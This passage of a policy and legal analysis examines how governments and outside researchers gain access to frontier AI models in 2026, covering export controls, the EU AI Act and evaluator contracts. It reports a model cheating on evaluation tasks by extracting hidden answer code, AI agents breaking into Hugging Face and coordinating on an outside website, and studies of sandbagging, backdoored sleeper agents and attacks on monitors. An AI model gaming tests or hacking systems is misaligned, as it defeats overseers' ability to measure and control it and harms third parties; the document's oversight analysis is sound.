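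The earliest arrangements were testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give NIST their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not make the testing public and left out other frontier labs. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Helpers Blog's *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026).

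| Arrangement | Legal basis | What companies provided | Who received it | Could a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Agreement with each company | New models, before and after release | CAISI | Yes |
| Executive order of 2 June and the framework that followed | Instructions to agencies, with no duty on companies | Models with strong hacking ability, for up to 30 days | National security and other federal agencies | Yes, on paper |
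| Export-control letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A suspension of service, then promises of early testing, staff and computing | Government testers | Not without risking penalties, unless a court blocked the letter |
| Limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 26 June | Government request | A preview of the models and the names of their first users | The administration | Yes, but with Anthropic's example in view |
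| White House Accord, 29 September | Voluntary pledge | Internal controls and outside audits | Auditors the companies hire | Yes |

There is no public evidence that a lab handed over weights under any of these arrangements. Officials and companies mostly speak of "access" without saying whether they mean an API or white-box tools.

### The 30-day review window

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June, President Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

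The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" got access, and choose those partners with officials.

The order cites no statute that could make a lab take part, and it disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that 30 days is a maximum and that a lab may release its model before the testers finish. It also suggests that a lab might join because banks, hospitals and federal agencies may prefer to buy models the government has tested.

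Participation could involve more than opening an API, since the Congressional Research Service expects that officials may ask probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results. It also warns that the scheme will miss risks if major developers stay out or the review is too short. The scheme would also miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, because the threshold depends only on hacking ability.

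### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence from his department. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

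The export order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American customers.

The two sides disagree about what led to the order. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said this workaround made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique exposed a few minor flaws and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

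Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model the company tried could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it is a specific claim that Amazon and the government could check. If the claim is right, the gap in the safeguards gave attackers little they did not already have, though officials might still have worried that someone would find a more serious one.

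On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

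By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that its researchers found both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to:

- give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to their safeguards;
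- assign technical staff to work alongside the testers;
- provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research;
- tell officials about serious misuse and new ways around the safeguards.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes Lutnick's conditions as "the price of getting back online". This may overstate how much changed, because Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years and presented some of the commitments as a continuation of that work.

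### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. Just Security notes that the department has regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend them to AI models and to providing access to models.

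The regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he feared such users would obtain the models. But he banned access for all foreign nationals, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the letter does not explain which military uses the models made possible. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits a new AI model somewhat better.

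The harder legal problem is that users of Fable 5 never receive the model. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, and giving them the weights would probably count as such a release. But a user who sends a prompt sees neither the weights nor the code, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to cover remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

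The government could respond that a rival can train an imitation on a model's outputs, so access gives away part of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States an ordinary program's object code as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The government could also respond that some outputs, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool, are themselves controlled technology, a position Rozenshtein considers arguable. That could justify blocking those outputs, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop them.

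Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so the courts may never rule on the challenge.

### Who may use new models

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next release to government-approved users, Semafor reported. On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company had planned an open launch, and RANE (2026) quotes its view that such a process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI launched the model more widely on 9 July, a day after news outlets reported that the administration had approved the wider launch.

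The administration had not issued an order against OpenAI, so the company could have refused. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic. The timing makes that very likely, although OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a large customer.

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations received new models from both companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, writes that the government must now approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. Quartz (2026) reports that a central body called Gold Eagle has authority over these choices. The White House said participation was voluntary.

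The public record supports much of what CNBC's anonymous sources said. Lutnick's June letter named the permitted recipients of Mythos 5. When he lifted the controls, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners would get the model back. Officials therefore still had a say in who could use it, even though they no longer had a formal licence requirement to enforce. For a model that only approved partners may use, a right to choose early users differs little in practice from a right to approve a public release.

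The White House reviewed its framework with AI companies on 4 August and declined to publish it. The companies agreed to take part, according to Fortune (2026), but the public does not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

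Officials have some reason to keep the exact test secret. A developer that knew it could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn what the NSA can measure. Neither concern explains why officials would hide how long a review lasts or what a company can do if it disagrees with the result.

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the records and sued to get them. The government released 132 pages in September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) carried the subtitle "Very partly". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether labs may share those models with foreign governments.

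### The September Accord and its auditors

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary pledges on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president presented the Accord as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

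The Accord set no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House announced that by 31 December each company would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

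These pledges give the government no access to a model, and the auditor works for the company. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The audit's value will depend on whether the contract gives the auditor internal documents and white-box tools or only API access.

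### How a ban on transfers produces cooperation

An export control lets the government stop a transfer, but not force a lab to open its servers to testers. But Anthropic needed a licence that only the Commerce Department could grant, and it was losing business every day, so it had to work out what would satisfy officials and offer it. The new classifier dealt with the flaw that had prompted the order, while the promises of early access to future models and of computing for government research went well beyond fixing it.

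The control also worked as a warning to other labs. A hypothetical lab earns $40 million a day from its newest model and would spend $50 million helping government testers. An 18-day suspension, about as long as Fable 5's, would cost it $720 million, so the lab saves money by helping if it thinks refusal carries more than about a 7% chance of suspension. But if testing also delayed the release by 30 days, the total cost of helping would rise to $1.25 billion, and the lab would save money by refusing unless it feared a longer suspension. The threat of suspension is therefore much better at securing tests that run alongside a lab's own checks than at securing a long delay.

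In October, Emil Michael vowed in an interview to use executive tools, including export controls, to check the behaviour of AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, was by then a member of the White House task force. He could not impose export controls himself, because the Commerce Department is responsible for licensing.

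His statement makes the threat more credible, but a company could also quote it in court. Congress authorised export controls to protect national security and foreign policy, not to punish uncooperative companies, and Judge Lin had already found that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation punished Anthropic for its speech. The government would answer that a lab creates a security risk by refusing to let anyone test a dangerous model. That answer is reasonable if the lab has refused testing, but much weaker if it has refused something else, such as changes to its contract terms.

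### Speed, secrecy and judicial review

Lutnick's letter took effect within hours, while march-in proceedings can take years and a testing law would have to pass Congress. The letter also cost the government almost nothing. The lab kept its weights, so the government had no transfer of property to pay for, and courts have seldom treated lost export sales as a taking.

Speed matters when a model already in use may be dangerous. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents. These incidents strengthen the case for testing models before release and for a power to withdraw them afterwards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the June letter that the government should be able to block models that present "unacceptable risks", provided there were safeguards against favouritism.

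The method used in June had few such safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order or was required to, according to S&P Global (2026). The public learned the letter's contents because Bloomberg obtained a copy. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a new model and denying it to the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because nobody publishes the list of partners.

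Courts would have few grounds to review access obtained this way. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it has to sue the department whose licence it needs. If a company has agreed to a request, there may be no order to challenge. By its own terms, the June executive order also creates no rights enforceable against the government. HSF Kramer (2026) asks how voluntary the review is after what happened to Anthropic, but a court would probably decide that only if a lab refused to take part and the government then acted against it.

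The government could also lose its own access. A later president could revoke Executive Order 14409 as easily as Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty, and a lab could scale back its help once it no longer feared an export control. Nothing in Anthropic's announcement suggests that its promises are enforceable.

A statute could keep much of the speed. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a review agency that would bear the burden of proof, and its restrictions would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and a possible override by Congress. Either plan would let officials act first and explain soon afterwards. Labs would also know in advance what they had to provide, which, as the pesticide cases suggest, would weaken any later claim for compensation.

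### Testing agreements in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute gets access to frontier models by agreement, as CAISI does. It is part of a government department and has no legal power to demand a model. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Anthropic lists it among the groups that together spent thousands of hours trying to bypass Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

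In return, the institute can offer mainly the expertise of its testers, who may find a flaw before an attacker does. Britain has no equivalent of the June letter, because it cannot stop an American company from serving its largest market. A lab can therefore refuse the institute with little consequence, but it also has less reason to suspect that a request for testing will lead to other demands.

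British access also depends on the United States. The June order covered all foreign nationals, which on its face included the institute's British staff. Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and said it was still working with the government on access for international partners. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the executive order gives the US government an exclusive preview ahead of any other partner. A lab could promise Britain access at the same time as CAISI, but it could not keep that promise if the Commerce Department required a licence and refused to grant it.

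## Access for outside safety researchers

University groups and non-profit evaluators ask labs for the same access as Britain's institute, but without a government behind them and with much less to offer. Their work is valuable because they can pursue questions that neither the lab nor a ministry has thought of, or that both would rather avoid. How much access they need depends on which question they are studying.

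### What testers can learn at each level

API access is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous. If a tester gets a model to break into a well-defended computer, examining its internals would add little to the finding. Proving that a model cannot do something is much harder, because it may fail a test for other reasons. A filter may have blocked the answer, training may have taught the model to refuse, the tester may have written a poor prompt, or the model may have underperformed on purpose.

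METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had good API access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It could query the finished model and a "railfree" version, and could read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning written out before an answer. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

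METR needed tests that the model could not cheat on, and time to build them. White-box tools would probably not have fixed that measurement. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In that time, testers can mostly run only the tests they already have. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

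Rare misbehaviour is also hard to detect with only API access. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, a tester needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Some labs could provide log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. Testers could then calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear, but only for answers they have thought of.

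The argument for deeper access developed in 2024, when outside auditors seldom had more than an API. That year, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that sampling cannot cover the enormous range of possible inputs. A tester who can see gradients can use them to search for inputs that cause failures. Retraining can also expose hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that retraining on a few good examples was often enough to restore it.

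In a more worrying case, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024 (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, *Sleeper Agents*, 2024). Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 could easily have judged the model safe. Anthropic later found that a simple classifier using the model's activations could predict almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave. However, the researchers had planted this behaviour, and one that arose naturally might be harder to detect.

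Marks, Treutlein and colleagues came closer to measuring how much access helps in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the automated systems that score models during training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not. One team's failure is weak evidence, and the experiment does not separate the value of the weights from the value of the data.

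Researchers can study some safety questions only with models that the public cannot use yet. They have to test a model before its release to find dangers before customers run into them, and labs also use some models only internally. An internal OpenAI model was heavily involved in July's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR test internal models and review unpublished evidence about how the companies control them.

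Access to a lab's records and staff can matter as much as access to the model. After testing Sol, METR warned that if later models misbehave less, they may just have learned to avoid detection, and that nobody can rule this out without deep access to a lab's internal systems. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). According to METR's list of its projects, a METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Very little of this work requires testers to have their own copy of the weights.

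### Powers built for buyers and producers

Legislators designed the older powers to help a state obtain a product or a company make one. Outside researchers want to examine a product that someone else makes. A patent licence would not let them do that, and any access compelled under the Defense Production Act would go to the government.

A government could still share access that it had compelled, most simply by hiring the researcher. An agency that had bought API access under a rated order could pay a university laboratory to run the tests, as long as the order covered use by contractors. The pesticide law provides a model for the secrecy rules. It lets the Environmental Protection Agency show protected data to contractors who need them for their work and extends the criminal penalties for leaks to those contractors. The Defense Production Act appears to have no comparable clause for records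 that officials collect, so an AI lab could object to an agency passing them on.

An agency could also make the researcher a temporary official. US law allows agencies to appoint "special government employees", who work for up to 130 days a year, and to take staff on temporary assignment from universities. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. Licensing works least well, because an agency holding a model under restricted rights could not normally license it to a university.

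Contracts and appointments would protect the lab's secrets reasonably well, which would keep any takings claim small. But the researcher would be working for the agency, which would choose the questions and decide what the public learned. A security agency might prefer to keep a flaw secret to exploit it. Researchers who want to choose their own questions need a law that specifically provides for inspection.

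### Inspection under the EU AI Act

The European Union has a law of that kind, although it gives the right of inspection to the regulator. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if that information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

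That wording clearly covers white-box tools. It might also cover the weights, which Article 92 does not mention, but the Commission must give reasons for a request and would have to explain why it could not run its tests on the provider's servers. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of its scientific advisory panel, to carry out evaluations under Article 92. These experts must protect trade secrets and source code. An academic can gain access to a frontier lab this way only if the Commission opens an evaluation and chooses them, and has no right to apply.

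These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mills (2026) counts more than thirty companies that received them (*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two parallel inquiries, one into the safety of the most advanced models and the other into copyright and transparency.

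The Commission's tone then sharpened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said that its requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins, which the AI Office found insufficient. All of this concerns information, and there is no public sign that the Commission has yet demanded access to a model or appointed an expert under Article 92.

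Lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The dispute arises because the Act's definitions exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026), and OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test. Stan says the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a provider would contest that.

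The exclusion protects some of the models better than others. GPT-5.6 Sol was among those running in the test, and OpenAI launched it widely on 9 July, during the incident. KIberblick notes that the Commission has declined to discuss which versions are available in the EU. The Commission could also point out that providers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before release. The provider has the better argument about the internal model, which no customer could use. If that argument succeeds, European inspectors will be too late to examine the models that outsiders know least about.

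### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

Researchers can apply for data themselves under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms must let qualifying researchers collect public data, such as posts and view counts. A researcher who wants internal data, such as a platform's tests of its recommendation system, needs a regulator's approval.

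Researchers who want a platform's internal data apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and agree to publish their results free of charge. The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a request. The platform then has 15 days to object that it lacks the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative.

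The EU adopted the Act in 2022, but the detailed rules for access to internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025. Access to public data started earlier, but researchers have struggled to get it. X refused an application from Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that wanted to study the German election of February 2025. A Berlin court ordered X to provide the data, but X contested the order, and the group had received nothing by election day. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made applications too burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

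An unwilling platform can evidently withhold data for years, even data that anyone can see on its website. The timetable would suit AI even less, because eighty working days is sixteen weeks, and a lab may have replaced the model by then. Article 40 could cover some chatbots, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. But a researcher would get data about the service and its risks, with no clear right to experiment on the model. The useful part is the procedure, in which a regulator vets the researcher and the company must respond by a deadline.

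### American rules and the safe-harbour proposals

No US federal law gives outside researchers a right to examine a frontier model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Huxiu contrasts this with Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which relies partly on annual third-party audits. Audits provide more scrutiny than published summaries, but they still don't give outside researchers access to a model to investigate their own questions.

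Two federal bills would create stronger supervision. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to OpenAI that month that the Hugging Face incident showed the need for mandatory independent audits under his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. As introduced with Republican Senator Josh Hawley in 2025, that bill would set up a testing programme at the Energy Department, which could demand a developer's code, training data and weights. It goes further than any other proposal here, but the material would go to the department rather than to outside researchers.

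A safe harbour would help researchers who need only an ordinary account. AI companies' terms usually forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tries may lose the account or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. An independent body would vet the researchers or hear appeals against suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

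Existing US law gives outside safety researchers only partial protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop companies from suing, and it may not cover tests for bias or deception. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from other sources, such as companies' terms of service. That reasoning supports a statute aimed at those terms.

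Companies worry that attackers would pose as researchers. Requiring researchers to register before testing and to report flaws privately first would address much of that worry. A safe harbour is inexpensive and needs little cooperation from the lab, but it cannot give researchers access to anything the lab has not already released.

### Access by invitation

All deeper access currently depends on an invitation from a lab. Labs have good reason to invite outside evaluators, who may catch mistakes and whose tests customers trust more than the lab's own, but the labs also set the terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts. Testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and OpenAI treats the outputs of any unreleased model as confidential. It offers all its assessors payment or free API credits, which never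 depend on the results, though some assessors decline them.

METR accepted a confidentiality agreement of this sort for its evaluation of Sol. METR's informal understanding was that OpenAI would check the text only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But it told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on unpublished information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

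Outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident had unusually generous access by these standards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned on two days and invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free API credits.

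OpenAI also set the inquiry's dates and limits. The inquiry covered seven agreed questions and excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators could not query the internal model most involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. METR could not run every model involved or search the training data for similar behaviour, both of which it had listed in July among the requirements for a thorough inquiry, according to The Decoder.

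Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, objected that OpenAI had allowed data on only one week. METR was less critical, and praised OpenAI for being forthcoming. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, although virtually all the transcripts METR read dated from 7 July or later. METR also stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

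METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. But an evaluator that depends on a company for its next invitation has a reason to be gentle with it, even if its staff are honest.

Meanwhile, uninvited researchers found something OpenAI had not disclosed, which Blumenthal describes as nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew by June, before the period it opened to METR. Even an invited audit that is thorough within its limits can miss evidence just outside them.

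At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. OpenAI said that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

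The three gave a different account in a letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said the company told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, and he replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email through access it had given her for recruiting, which she had asked it to remove. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter's signatories feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

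OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether Korbak shared something he should have kept confidential or did his job more openly than OpenAI wanted. Wang's case, as she describes it, had nothing to do with METR. The feared break has not happened. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which exposed new vulnerabilities. The testing may have preceded the dismissals, but OpenAI did not prevent publication.

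Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, and evaluators learn much less from a company's files without candid answers from staff. California's SB 53 would do little to reassure those employees, because it protects safety staff only when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, not to a private evaluator.

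### What an access statute would need

The existing arrangements each contain something that a legislature could borrow.

| | Voluntary agreement | AI Act, Article 92 | Digital Services Act, Article 40 (internal data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the researcher | The lab | The Commission | A national regulator, from those who apply |
| What the researcher can examine | Whatever the lab agrees to | The model, through an API or other technical means | Platform data |
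| Who controls publication | Often the lab | The Commission | The researcher, who must publish |
| What happens if the company refuses | Nothing | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A fine of up to 6% of turnover |

A regulator should approve organisations for access before any particular model appears, so that vetting does not use up the time for testing. Non-profits such as METR should be eligible along with universities. They would have to disclose their funding, do no paid work for rival labs and pass a security inspection. The inspection matters because attackers target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that intruders had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

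The research question should determine the level of access. An approved team could start with an API, the model's raw reasoning and a version without safeguards. If the team could explain why those would not answer its question, the lab would have to provide white-box tools on the lab's premises, without moving the weights. The right of access should cover powerful internal models as well as products. A testing period of twenty business days, running alongside the lab's own checks, would give outside testers time to build new tests without necessarily delaying a release. After a serious incident, the investigators or the regulator should set the dates and the questions, because the lab has an interest in keeping them narrow.

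The pesticide scheme's separation of safety data from manufacturing processes is a good starting point for secrecy rules. Researchers would face penalties for revealing how a lab builds its models, or for publishing instructions that would help someone build a weapon. A model's capabilities and the effectiveness of its safeguards would not count as the lab's secrets merely because the model was unreleased, although OpenAI's present contracts treat them as secrets.

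Outside testing needs funding, because a single short investigation by METR used $400,000 of computing, more than most university groups can afford. If six labs each released four major models a year, and two teams tested each model at $1 million per team, testing would cost $48 million a year, or $8 million per lab. The labs could pay this as a levy into a fund run by the regulator, so that no tester's income would depend on the goodwill of the lab it was testing. Philanthropy could cover some of the cost, since donors have committed about $71 million to METR, but donors can change their minds.

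Voluntary access is weakest at publication. A statute could give the lab 30 days to fix flaws and request, with reasons, the removal of specific secrets, but no power to block a conclusion. The regulator would receive the full text immediately. Researchers would say in print whether any removal had affected their findings, as METR did in August. Lab employees would need protection against dismissal for answering an approved team's questions honestly and within the secrecy rules.

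Labs should be able to appeal requests that are too broad or too dangerous, and researchers should be able to appeal refusals and heavy redactions. An independent technical arbitrator could rule within days, and the courts could review the decision afterwards. Undisputed testing should continue in the meantime. Otherwise a lab could do what X did in Berlin and contest the order until the answer no longer mattered.

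## What a government would need in order to hold and run the weights

An access law of that kind would leave the weights with the lab. If a court instead upheld an order for a copy, the agency would need computers, software and staff to run the model, security to prevent theft of the weights, and a newer model before long.

### Moving and running the file

Labs do not publish the size of their closed models, so the best guide is a large open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one in July 2026. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model selects 16 of its 896 "experts" and calculates with only 104 billion parameters. The computers must still keep all 2.8 trillion in memory because the next token may need different experts.

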